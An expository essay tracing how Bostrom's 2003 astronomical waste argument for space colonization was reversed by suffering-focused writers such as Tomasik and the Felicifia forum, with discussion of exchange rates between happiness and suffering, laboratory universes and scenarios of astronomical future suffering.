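# From Astronomical Waste to Astronomical Suffering: How an Argument for Colonizing Space Was Turned Around

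## Bostrom's 2003 argument and the assumption that can be reversed

The astronomical waste argument is the claim that if we delay colonizing space or never do it, an enormous number of worthwhile lives will never be lived. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published in the journal *Utilitas*. The argument has since become a standard reason for ranking humanity's survival above nearly every other cause. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

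Bostrom's argument combines a physical estimate of how many people the nearby universe could support with a moral assumption that their existence would be good. Between 2008 and 2011, suffering-focused writers, who give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, adopted his population figures but questioned the assumption. If those lives would be bad on balance, the same figures measure the size of a catastrophe.

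### Counting the lost lives

Stars are burning now, irreversibly losing energy that benefits almost no one. Bostrom asks how many minds an advanced civilization could have sustained with that energy.

Bostrom already had one estimate of the loss from delay available. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced an online symposium whose first two papers were an early version of Bostrom's and one by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković. Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, treats starlight as wasted computation. An expanded version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, gives the full calculation. The stars of our local supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, shine with at least 10¹² (one followed by twelve zeros) times the power of the sun. A century of that light, converted into information processing with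 perfect efficiency, would yield about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Ćirković assumes ten percent efficiency and divides by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of one human being. The result is 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes lost for each century of delay, though Ćirković concedes that any such estimate is "notoriously difficult, speculative".

Bostrom thinks this is the wrong way to get a lower bound, because no known technology comes close to putting all that lost entropy to use. (Ćirković had assumed a tenth of it, which hardly weakens the complaint.) So he counts differently, from machines that engineers have at least sketched:

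- The Virgo Supercluster, another name for the same region, contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could draw about 10⁴² operations per second from each star.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer, and simulating a convincing environment for it adds little.

Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second. Dividing by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated brains running at once. If each life lasts about a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

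Bostrom also offers a biological version of the argument for readers who doubt that a simulated brain would have experiences. Suppose an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge, and that is true for his own conclusion. But the gap between his biological and digital estimates matters a good deal for the reversal. The digital estimate is larger by a factor of 10¹⁵, so anyone who accepts it accepts that practically all the lives at stake would be lived by software. What we know about how human lives go is poor evidence about how those lives would go.

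### Why safety outranks speed

Bostrom argues that speed is the wrong goal, even though he calculates that colonizing space one second sooner is worth more than 10²⁹ lives. Ćirković more or less draws the obvious lesson that humanity should hurry. He warns that too cautious an approach to colonization may forfeit a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity could have had.

His reason is that we might never colonize space. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This is broader than extinction risk, since a civilization could survive and still lose most of its potential.

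To compare the two losses, suppose that a colonized supercluster would produce the same amount of value every year for T years. A delay of d years then costs d years' worth of value. Lowering the chance of total failure by a probability p gains, on average, p × T years' worth. The two balance when

d = p × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of even a billion years is ten million years, which is why Bostrom can say that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a year of delay does no more harm than a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of failure. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent is negligible on that scale. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four".

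The annual value appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels, so the ratio stays the same if that value is negative. Each second of delay would then spare 10²⁹ bad lives, and whether colonization happens at all would still matter vastly more than when it happens, but delay and failure to colonize would be good rather than bad. The reversal is imperfect because Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes futures where a civilization survives with its potential ruined. Such a civilization might be large and miserable, and nobody who cares about suffering should welcome it.

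The astronomical figures also depend on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom considers the alternative, a "person-affecting" utilitarianism on which we owe concern mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty, but it would no longer outweigh every other concern. If some living people might survive long enough to enjoy a colonized universe, which he thinks has a probability of at least one percent, a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, since people who die of old age next year would miss the benefit. But the trillions of possible people lost with each second of delay no longer count, because they give us no general reason to act. Anyone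 who adopts this view to avoid Bostrom's conclusion therefore cannot use his population figures to argue against him.

### The worthwhile-lives assumption

Bostrom says very little about whether the lives would be good. He assumes that "the human lives that could have been created would have been worthwhile ones" and calls this "a weak assumption", meaning that it claims little and so should be easy to grant. His reasons are that people commonly suppose even present human lives are typically worthwhile, and that a civilization advanced enough to colonize the supercluster would probably be able to provide at least the minimal conditions for a life worth living.

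The appeal to common opinion has some support. Contestabile (2022) grants that surveys such as the World Happiness Report suggest there are more happy than suffering people. But these surveys cover only humans on Earth. Applying their results to 10³⁸ simulated humans is a large extrapolation, and they don't cover any other creatures that a spacefaring civilization might create.

The appeal to technology has a different gap, because it concerns only what a civilization could do, not what it would choose to do or for whom. Rich societies today could easily afford better conditions for farm animals. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, cites a review of American farming by Norwood and Lusk, which he considers generally even-handed. They judged that chickens raised for meat do not suffer on a large scale, but gave negative welfare scores to caged laying hens, veal calves and nearly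 all pigs. Being able to improve welfare does not ensure that a society will do so, and Bostrom gives no argument that this would be different in space.

Bostrom shows that his conclusion applies to more than utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty will also regret the waste, provided they think that value adds up across people, that each person's contribution doesn't shrink as the population grows, and that the future shouldn't be discounted. The conclusion still holds if these conditions are only partly met. They help a critic just as much, because if welfare adds up across 10³⁸ people, misery does too.

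### How much happiness for how much suffering

Whether the lives would be worthwhile in total depends partly on facts about them and partly on how one weighs the good against the bad. Classical utilitarianism holds that we should maximize total happiness minus total suffering, giving equal weight to equal amounts. Magnus Vinding once held this view, and he recalls in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022) that he used to consider the absence of sentient life tragic. On that view, an empty galaxy that could have held happy beings is a loss even though nobody is there to miss anything.

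Negative utilitarianism is the view that only reducing suffering counts, or that it always takes priority over adding happiness. The idea is usually traced to Karl Popper, who wrote in 1945 that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. R. N. Smart named the view in 1958 and raised what is still the best-known objection to it, that its followers would have to approve of destroying the world. *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by Toby Ord (2013), sorts the view's forms by strength. Happiness has no value in the absolute form. It has some value in the lexical form, but no amount outweighs even a pinprick. In the lexical-threshold form, happiness can outweigh minor pains but not suffering beyond a certain point.

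Ord's "weak" form, which other writers call negative-leaning utilitarianism, is the view that happiness counts, but a large amount of it is needed to outweigh a small amount of severe suffering. The exchange rate is the number of units of happiness a person thinks are needed to outweigh one unit of suffering.

Brian Tomasik (2013), a writer on reducing suffering, shows how someone could arrive at any of these positions from ordinary intuitions. In *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism* he sets out a trio of thoughts that cannot all be true:

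- Enough happiness can make up for a mild pain.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other.
- Nothing could make up for a day in hell, which he pictures as drowning in lava with the nerves intact.

The argument about finite differences uses a chain of small steps. A day at 1,000°C seems less bad than ten days at 999°C, which seem less bad than a hundred days at 998°C, and so on down to a merely uncomfortable 50°C. If each step makes only a finite difference, the day at 1,000°C is only finitely worse than the discomfort, and enough happiness could compensate for it. Someone convinced that no amount of happiness could do so has to deny either that happiness can offset even small pains, which leads to negative utilitarianism, or that pains differ only finitely, which leads to a lexical threshold. Giving up that conviction leaves a negative-leaning view with a very high exchange rate between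 happiness and suffering. Tomasik does not know which of these three claims to reject.

Ord thinks the idea of an exchange rate is confused. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for one unit of suffering to count double. If the units measure moral importance, equal amounts matter equally by definition. If they measure contribution to a person's wellbeing, a negative-leaning utilitarian must condemn some bargains that are good for everyone involved. Suppose we all want to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the bargain is worth 10 − 50 = −40, so on this view we should be stopped from making it.

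Units of happiness and suffering can be defined in at least two ways. Benthamite, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, proposes a physical standard. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. Tomasik instead bases his units on the judgments of a typical utilitarian who is not suffering-focused. Either convention makes the exchange rate between happiness and suffering meaningful, but the rate depends on the convention, so two people who both say "a thousand to one" may not agree if they use different units.

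Ord's mutually beneficial bargain is the stronger objection, but it is strongest when the same person gets both the suffering and the happiness. Colonizing space would mostly give them to different people, and Popper was addressing that situation in his remark about one person's pain and another's pleasure.

Ord also wrote that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* names several who have defended it or something close to it, including Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger. The critique also distinguishes giving suffering more weight from accepting utilitarianism. A person can believe that suffering matters more than happiness and that destroying the world is forbidden, so Smart's objection does not apply to everyone who rejects equal weights.

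### One line of algebra

The whole dispute fits into a single formula:

value = N × (h − k·s)

Here N is the number of lives, h and s are the average happiness and suffering in each life, and k is the exchange rate between them. The bracket determines whether the total value is positive or negative, and N scales it. An empty universe has N = 0 and so a value of zero, which means colonization counts as good if its value is above zero and bad if it is below.

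| View | What happens to the bracket | When a populated universe beats an empty one |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | k = 1 | When h is greater than s |
| Negative-leaning utilitarianism | k is finite and well above 1 | When h is more than k times s |
| Lexical-threshold view | No finite k works for the worst suffering | Only if no suffering passes the threshold |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | h drops out | Never; at best they tie |

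Bostrom's physics only affects N. His assumption that the lives would be worthwhile amounts to saying that the bracket is positive. With N at 10³⁸, a bracket even slightly above or below zero makes the total enormously good or enormously bad. Two people could therefore agree on all the physics, differ slightly about the bracket, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to colonize space.

In the same Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik guesses that a typical utilitarian would expect humanity's future to contain between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. On the negative-leaning view, his own exchange rate between suffering and happiness would be over a million to one. Even in the most generous case, with h = 1,000 and s = 1, a rate of a million makes the bracket 1,000 − 1,000,000, or −999,000. At such a rate, the future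 comes out negative on any forecast an ordinary optimist would make. This is also why he thinks it makes little practical difference which form of negative utilitarianism he adopts.

Much lower rates can also change the sign. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 5,776 people in nine experiments to judge imaginary populations, and found that on average they gave suffering more weight than happiness. Contestabile, in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies that asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and the world total turns negative. The life evaluations are unchanged, so the change in sign comes from k alone. The result combines one group's moral weights with another group's ratings of their own lives, so it shouldn't be treated as a discovery about how people are faring.

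### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say space colonization would be bad because of suffering may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

They may mean that colonization would raise total suffering. Total suffering is N × s, so it grows with the population unless the average life contains none, or unless growth lowers the average fast enough to compensate. Bostrom could accept this and keep his conclusion. A large city contains more toothache than a village, but few people consider that an argument against cities. Rising total suffering is a decisive objection to colonization only for someone who gives happiness no weight, or too little to outweigh the added suffering.

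A bolder claim is that the average life would contain more suffering than happiness, with equal amounts weighted equally. This prediction, s > h, requires no unusual ethical views, and a classical utilitarian who believed it would have to reverse Bostrom's argument. Ord rejects a version restricted to human lives, partly because it implies that a murder is, other things equal, good for the victim. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that an impartial view should not be limited to humans, who are a tiny fraction of existing beings.

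With animals included, the prediction is harder to dismiss. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10,000 trillion ants, and notes that a single cod may produce a million fry or more, almost none of which survive to breed. If a typical animal life is short and consists largely of a painful death, suffering could already outweigh happiness. But he adds that creatures that die so young may be barely conscious, which would make their lives only slightly bad. The question is open even for Earth, where biologists can study the animals.

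The remaining claim is ethical. It holds that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, or that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. This can be true even if future lives would be much happier than ours, and showing that happiness is good does not refute it. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that someone can agree that an extra happy life improves the world and still deny that any number of such lives compensates for an extremely bad one.

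Mogensen derives the "at any rate" version, which sounds like fanaticism, from two premises that many people find plausible. The first is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that however many wonderful lives we add to the world, adding enough of the just-short lives alongside them makes the whole worse. So for any number of wonderful lives, some number of just-short lives would outweigh them, and since the ten billion agonized lives are worse still, they outweigh the wonderful lives too. By also assuming that any two populations can be ranked against each other, he strengthens the result so that a single tortured life outweighs any number of wonderful ones.

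Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. One way to avoid it is to accept that a vast number of slightly bad lives could be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another is to hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Both views have drawbacks. A large population also makes it harder to accept the conclusion and hope that the threshold is never reached. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. Ten billion is one in 10¹⁸ of them, so a civilization could prevent torture almost perfectly and still reach the threshold.

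## The first reversals: laboratory universes and a 2011 forum exchange

In an essay on laboratory universes, published under the pen name Alan Dawrst, Brian Tomasik argued that humans or their descendants might one day create new universes on purpose, and that this would create an infinite amount of suffering. He worried about what someone could do with a milligram of matter, whereas Bostrom's population figures require the energy of 10¹³ stars. The essay parallels Bostrom's reasoning about scale, since in both cases a modest chance of an enormous outcome outweighs almost everything else. But it isn't a reply to Bostrom's paper, and Tomasik doesn't discuss delays in colonization or the claim that future lives would be worthwhile. A direct challenge to that claim came in April 2011, on a small internet forum.

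### A universe from a milligram of matter

Inflation is the theory that the early universe went through a burst of exponential expansion. Ordinary matter thins out as space grows, but the material driving inflation keeps the same energy density however far it expands. A region whose volume grows a billionfold therefore contains a billion times as much energy (not counting gravitational energy, which is negative and offsets the increase). McCabe (2007), in *How to create a universe*, describes how a civilization might exploit this by making a small amount of matter in a laboratory inflate to the size of the observable universe.

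In many versions of the theory, the process never ends, which physicists call eternal inflation. Patches of the inflating region keep turning into ordinary universes, but the region grows faster than it loses volume to them. Andrei Linde, a founder of the theory, wrote that a milligram of matter in the right state might produce infinitely many universes this way.

Nobody knows whether a universe can be created in a laboratory. Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found in 1987 that, under plausible assumptions, the new universe would have to begin with a singularity, where the known laws of physics break down, though they thought quantum tunneling might offer a way around this. In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed starting from a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole. Physicists have never found one, and making one would take far more energy than any accelerator can supply.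 *Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman 2006) reviews approaches that avoid the singularity and concludes that creating a universe seems possible. Guth said it looked a little less likely than it had ten years earlier, and far from practical.

Tomasik admits that the creators would gain almost nothing. They would see a microscopic black hole that soon evaporated, but they could not enter the new universe or draw energy from it. He fears that people would create one anyway because it seemed "cool". To get a rough idea of public opinion, he asked about a hundred people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they would favor creating such universes. Thirty-seven said yes and 62 said no. Tomasik wants further surveys before anyone relies on this result. The majority against is also less reassuring than it looks, because if a single laboratory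 could create a universe, a minority could go ahead despite the opposition.

### From a nonzero chance to infinite suffering

Let q be the probability that a random new universe contains suffering. Among n universes, the expected number with suffering is n × q. If q is one in a trillion, a trillion universes will include, on average, one with suffering, and an infinite number of universes will include infinitely many with suffering.

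Tomasik cites the second Borel–Cantelli lemma for a stronger result. If the universes are independent and their probabilities of containing suffering sum to infinity, then infinitely many of them will contain it with probability one. If each universe has the same probability q, the sum q + q + q + … is infinite for any q above zero.

He also argues that random quantum events at the start of each universe would make every possible history happen infinitely often, including the Holocaust. The argument needs this randomness because an infinite list can leave things out, as the list of odd numbers leaves out 4. Linde adds that a universe started in a laboratory would probably inflate at too low an energy to branch into regions with different physical laws. This gives no reason to think q is zero, because if the new universes kept laws like ours, those laws would permit suffering.

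The same theorem also guarantees infinite happiness, as Tomasik conceded in an October 2008 interview with the blog the Hoover Hog, under the name Dawrst. But he had two reasons for expecting suffering to outweigh happiness. Life at the level of invertebrates or fish probably arises on far more planets than intelligent life does. And the smallest, most numerous animals have many more offspring than can survive. In a stable population, two parents leave two surviving young on average, so if they produce a thousand, 998 die early. Even the survivors' lives may be short and end badly. Tomasik said he would rather not exist than live a few weeks as a fly and die of venom in a spider's web.

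Part of this depends on whether creatures like flies feel anything. Tomasik put the probability that insects can suffer at about 0.2, but he thought a much lower probability would be enough for insect suffering to matter. With 10¹⁸ insects on Earth, even a one-in-a-million chance gives an expected 10¹² sentient insects, over a hundred for every human. Mogensen's concern that animals that die very young may be barely conscious also applies here.

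A larger gap in the argument is that simple life may arise much more often than intelligent life and still account for few of the minds that exist. If a typical planet with animals has Tomasik's 10¹⁸ insects, and only one such planet in 10¹⁹ produces a civilization that fills its supercluster with Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people, the simulated people would still outnumber the insects by ten to one. The value of a new universe would then depend mostly on how the simulated people fared. In 2008 Tomasik was not sure that a computer could be conscious, though he thought that if it could, simulated hells were a real possibility. Someone who shares that doubt can reasonably give more weight to the animals.

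### Dating the essay

Tomasik's website cannot have carried the essay before mid-2006. The *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* lists 12 June 2006 as the registration date of the site's original domain. In *History of this website*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik recalls that he first wrote to the philosopher David Pearce that month and that Pearce soon reserved the domain for him. Tomasik had been an ordinary utilitarian until then, and came to focus on suffering that year.

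The essay quotes McCabe's paper, which appeared in February 2007, but Tomasik constantly revises his pages and could have added the quotation later, so it doesn't show that he wrote the essay after that date. By October 2008 his interviewer was treating laboratory universes as an established theme of his work. He therefore first published on the subject between June 2006 and October 2008, and the best guess for the essay is 2007 or 2008.

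His argument also changed. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong by a contributor called multifoliaterose, quotes an earlier abstract in which Tomasik relied on the claim that many of the new organisms would have lives with far more pain than happiness. In the current version, he leads with endless repetitions of the Holocaust and appeals to several moral principles, including that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one, and that the happiness and beauty in new universes would not justify the torture that came with them. A reader who accepts either principle can condemn laboratory universes without estimating how most animals' lives go, but a classical utilitarian, who accepts neither, still needs that estimate.

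### If suffering is already infinite

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, raised the most serious objection. If infinitely many universes already exist, there is infinite suffering and infinite happiness whatever we do. Creating new universes could at most change the "measure" of each, meaning the weight we give to different parts of an infinite collection when we compare them. Cosmologists don't agree on which measure to use. Shulman says that new universes would change nothing under some proposals, and that other actions could more than offset their effect under others.

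His premise is a serious scientific possibility. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* describes a universe in which inflation has already naturally produced infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours, and infinitely many that differ from ours in any way the laws of physics allow.

A measure is hard to choose because proportions in an infinite set can depend on the order in which its members are listed. In the usual order, half of all whole numbers seem to be even. If they are listed as two odd numbers, then one even number, then two more odd ones, and so on, only a third seem to be even. Every number still appears once, because neither kind runs out. Nobody knows the right order for universes. The problem is still open, and *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) sets it aside and deals directly only with universes of finite size.

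Tomasik replies with his own picture, in which a bubble floats above every whole number and a second bubble is then added above each multiple of 25. Mathematicians would call the infinite collections before and after equal in size, yet it seems obvious that there are now more bubbles. He's right in the sense that every stretch of 25 numbers used to have 25 bubbles and now has 26, an increase of four percent. But the picture works because whole numbers come in a familiar order, which universes lack. His claim that suffering would dominate has the same problem, because it is also about proportions in an infinite collection.

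Still, concluding that nothing matters once the totals are infinite would undermine much more than Tomasik's argument. Bostrom points out in *Infinite Ethics* that a classical utilitarian would then have to treat ending world hunger and causing a famine as equivalent. The 10²⁹ lives he says we lose with each second of delay wouldn't matter either. One way to avoid this is to count only what our own actions cause. Delay would then matter again, but so would the infinitely many lives in a laboratory universe. Anyone who wants to keep Bostrom's conclusion and dismiss Tomasik's worry needs a rule that distinguishes the two, and Shulman's remark doesn't provide one.

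Tomasik says he could imagine changing his mind about this. He also has a strategic reason to welcome other people holding Shulman's view. Those who don't share his focus on suffering might want to create universes full of things they value, and they would have less reason to try if they thought extra universes didn't matter.

Multifoliaterose used the essay to test arguments for reducing existential risk. Suppose someone calculates that a billion-dollar project would lower the risk by one in 100,000, and that 10²⁵ years of healthy life are at stake. The project then saves 10²⁰ years, or 10¹¹ per dollar. If others doubt the model, that person can reply that it surely has at least a one in 100,000 chance of being right, which is enough for the project to beat every ordinary charity. By the same reasoning, multifoliaterose argues, we should perhaps put all our efforts into creating or preventing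 laboratory universes. We can't assume that good and bad universes cancel out, because nothing guarantees that each is matched by an equal and opposite one.

Tomasik took such reasoning a long way. He said in the Hoover Hog interview that he had become a Christian because of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. Bostrom's argument does not require anything so drastic, because a low enough probability makes its finite stakes unimportant, whereas an infinite stake remains infinite at any probability above zero. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it gets weaker if we replace "infinitely many universes" with a finite number far larger than Bostrom's, as multifoliaterose suggests.

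### Hedonic Treader's question

The direct challenge to Bostrom came on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. According to the EA Forum, Seth Baum started the original forum, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper created its replacement in 2008. In *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?*, posted on 19 April 2011, Hedonic Treader (2011) started from an estimate that colonizing space could add 10⁴¹ years of life and asked what those years would be like. They might belong to minds designed never to suffer, or they might include "10^30-10^40 additional torture victims".

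Hedonic Treader agreed with Bostrom that the scale of the future makes it matter more than any local question, but was troubled by how easily Bostrom and others assumed that the lives would be worth living. Hedonic Treader thought that with numbers this large, the assumption needed extremely thorough analysis, and asked whether the minds would be free to stop existing and whether many of them would desperately wish that no one had created them.

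The victim numbers are illustrations, and they don't quite fit the total. If each victim lived for a century, 10³⁰ victims would account for 10³² years, a billionth of the 10⁴¹. But 10⁴⁰ victims would account for 10⁴² years, ten times the total, so the top of the range is possible only if the victims live for less than about ten years. The range runs from a future almost entirely free of torture to one that contains little else, so we can't use it to judge which to expect.

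Hedonic Treader thought that a negative utilitarian should generally see an increase in existential risk as good, even if it meant more suffering on Earth, because a vast population would become less likely. For a classical utilitarian, the answer would depend on the quality of the lives in that population. The negative utilitarian conclusion holds only for risks that would prevent colonization, not for those that would leave a large, miserable civilization in place.

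### Aliens, progress and power

Jesper Östman replied that even a negative utilitarian might favor colonization. There could be astronomical amounts of suffering among aliens who never leave their planets, and colonizers who did not suffer much themselves could help them. Hedonic Treader answered with a paper on Earth's unusually steady climate. Its author had compared Earth and the solar system with simulated alternatives, and put the odds that the climate was this steady by chance at less than one in 100,000. If complex life needs such a steady climate, there may be few aliens to help.

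Östman lowered his estimate of the benefit by five orders of magnitude, while noting that it might still be high. A cut that large is right only if life needs a climate about as steady as Earth's. If life can survive in a much less steady climate, more planets could support it. Either way, the argument for helping aliens depends on his condition that the colonizers not bring more suffering than they relieve, which was the point in dispute.

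Carey agreed that increases in existential risk were good from a negative utilitarian perspective, but he gave happiness and suffering equal weight. His answer depended on whether people, on balance, are happy and make others happy, and whether they will get better at it. He was undecided about the first question, but he thought humans would more likely than not become increasingly ethical, and concluded that we should reduce existential risk.

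That conclusion doesn't follow from moral progress alone, because a civilization can improve and still cause more suffering than happiness. The expected value can also be negative even if a good future is more likely than a bad one. A 60 percent chance of a future worth +1 and a 40 percent chance of one worth −2 have an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Carey would need some reason to think that the bad futures are no worse than the good ones are good, and weighing happiness and suffering equally doesn't provide one.

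Another member, DanielLC, thought that people were unlikely to build a society where they were unhappy if they had the power to do otherwise. They might give animals bad lives, but energy is limited, and an expanding civilization wouldn't waste it on wildlife. A civilization that stayed too small to need all the energy would also be too small to matter much.

This argument is good when applied to the people in charge, but much weaker when applied to minds that have no power over how their society treats them. The point about energy is stronger, since a civilization that wants all of a star's output for itself has no reason to leave sunlight for gazelles and lions. But it rules out only suffering that serves no purpose, because even a thrifty civilization would spend energy on suffering that was useful.

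Tomasik suspected that suffering might be useful. He thought it plausible that civilizations would devote a fair fraction of their computing power to processes that involve suffering, either because suffering helps a program learn or because scientists run simulations with conscious inhabitants. He also suggested that humans could trade with aliens, offering easily obtained resources in return for fewer painful computations. Hedonic Treader thought the distances in space and time made such trade unlikely, and asked whether useful work requires pain.

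### Carrots and sticks

Hedonic Treader's example was a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which companies copy human brains into software and run the copies, called ems, as workers. Competition forces the ems to work long hours for wages that barely cover the cost of running them. This raises the question of how much of the work employers could get by rewarding ems and how much would require punishing them.

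David Pearce, the philosopher who helped Tomasik start his website, believes that pleasure could guide behavior without pain. Pain works by making some things feel worse than others, and he thinks differences between degrees of pleasure could do the same. He calls these differences "gradients of bliss", a phrase that also appears in the title of a 2013 essay in his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017). A creature made this way would never feel bad, but it would still avoid a fire because standing near it would feel less wonderful.

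Hedonic Treader proposed testing the idea on suffocation. Low oxygen makes us desperate to breathe. Neuroscientists could model that response in detail and then look for a design that produced an intense lust for breathing instead. The test would have to show that the new design worked equally well and that it felt different, since a craving strong enough to drive someone underwater to the surface might still be the same agony.

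Simple learning programs give Pearce some support. Suppose a program learns to collect as much reward as possible in a task that never ends. We could score its mistakes −10 and its successes 0, or add 100 to both and score them 90 and 100. The best strategy is the same either way, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. But if the program can end the task, it does best to stop early when every score is negative and to carry on when every score is positive. So all-positive rewards can often replace penalties, but sometimes the switch changes what the program does. And no one has shown that a negative score feels bad to the program or that a positive one feels good.

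Hedonic Treader noticed an exception that holds even if Pearce is right about learning. Torture can be used as a weapon, and humans have often used it that way. Someone who threatens torture to win a conflict wants the victim to suffer, so a milder degree of bliss wouldn't serve the purpose.

Östman did not expect ems to suffer much. Hanson thought they would be happy, and competition would push employers to copy the most productive workers. Those would be dedicated workaholics, who produce far more than miserable forced laborers. Employers might run the copies only in states of peak productivity. Such a narrow existence need not be painful, though some people would deny that it was a good life.

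The comparison with forced labor is weaker than it looks. Human captives work badly partly because they resist, escape and need guards. An employer who could edit or restart a worker would have fewer of these problems, so misery might reduce output less. And a workaholic driven by anxiety may be very productive without being happy.

Östman worried mainly that crude learning by reward and punishment might be the best method for demanding tasks. Tomasik answered that this was what he'd had in mind, and added that developers might also try out enormous numbers of minds and keep the few that overcame the obstacles put in front of them, much as evolution does with wild animals. The workers selected this way could be as contented as Östman expected while most of the minds tried were not.

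### Leaving survival aside

Tomasik chose "to punt on the question" of whether anyone should try to raise or lower existential risk. He supported work that would lead our descendants, if there are any, to reduce suffering instead of multiplying it. So he donated to two animal charities, Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, hoping that concern for farm animals would eventually grow into concern for wild ones.

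Let p be the probability that humans survive and colonize space, and V the value of the future if they do. The expected value is p × V. Raising p is good if V is positive and bad if V is negative, so anyone who works on survival needs to know the sign of V. Raising V is good in either case, because it makes a good future better or a bad one less bad. Tomasik could therefore support raising V without settling the argument with Carey and DanielLC.

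Whether human survival was good or bad could even depend on how far ahead one looked. Tomasik thought it "could very well be net beneficial" if we ignore space and consider only the wild animals that will live on Earth over the next two billion years, because people destroy habitats and so prevent some animals from existing and suffering. He judged the typical wild animal's life to be bad, which also led him to expect suffering to dominate in laboratory universes.

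The weak point of his plan is the long causal chain from a leaflet about chickens to the values of a civilization spread across galaxies. Hedonic Treader doubted even the first link, saying that most people would not take veganism seriously while it was inconvenient and that arguments about guilt put them off. In this view, cheap, convincing substitutes for meat and eggs had to come first, and then democracies might accept a ban on using sentient beings as resources. If that is right, someone who wants to improve V should fund food technology before moral persuasion.

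## Tomasik's 2011 scenarios: wildlife, simulations and suffering subroutines

By late 2011 the debate on Felicifia still lacked detailed examples. Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked for descriptions of specific futures with a lot of suffering. On 13 December Tomasik replied with three. People might spread wild animals to other planets. They might run sentient simulations, in which the simulated creatures have experiences. Or their computers might rely on suffering subroutines, components of a larger computation that suffer while doing useful work.

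He offered these to get people thinking and did not claim that they covered most of the probability. He later expanded the list into an essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), which he revised until 2019. The essay keeps all three scenarios, adds a heading for "black swans" that nobody has thought of yet, and gives a probability of about 70 percent that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Each scenario assumes that the creatures or programs in question can suffer and that someone will create them anyway.

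### Wild animals on other planets

Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere and climate until life from Earth can survive there, first microbes and perhaps eventually animals. Directed panspermia, which takes less work, means sending hardy microbes to a lifeless planet and leaving them to evolve for billions of years. If either method leads to animals, Tomasik expects their lives to resemble those of wild animals on Earth, most of which die soon after birth.

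Some people support seeding other planets with life. In an essay on wildlife in space, Tomasik describes the "panbiotic ethics" of the chemist Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the mass of living things multiplied by the time they live, measured in kilogram-years. Mautner adds that the quality of life matters too, but his basic measure gives a tonne of bacteria the same value as a tonne of elephants living for the same time. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that aliens might have seeded Earth this way. They opposed seeding other planets for the time being because it might harm life already there, but they seemed willing to support it if we became convinced that we were alone in the galaxy. They weren't worried about what the descendants of our own microbes might feel.

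As with laboratory universes, a few enthusiasts might be able to carry out directed panspermia even if most people opposed it. Soryl and Sandberg (2025) argue in *To seed or not to seed* that humans could soon attempt it and might succeed. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, they think a one-kilogram capsule of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough, and the spores could survive for millions of years in transit. Genetic changes might also make evolution run about a thousand times faster after landing. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that small countries and rich individuals will soon be able to afford such a mission.

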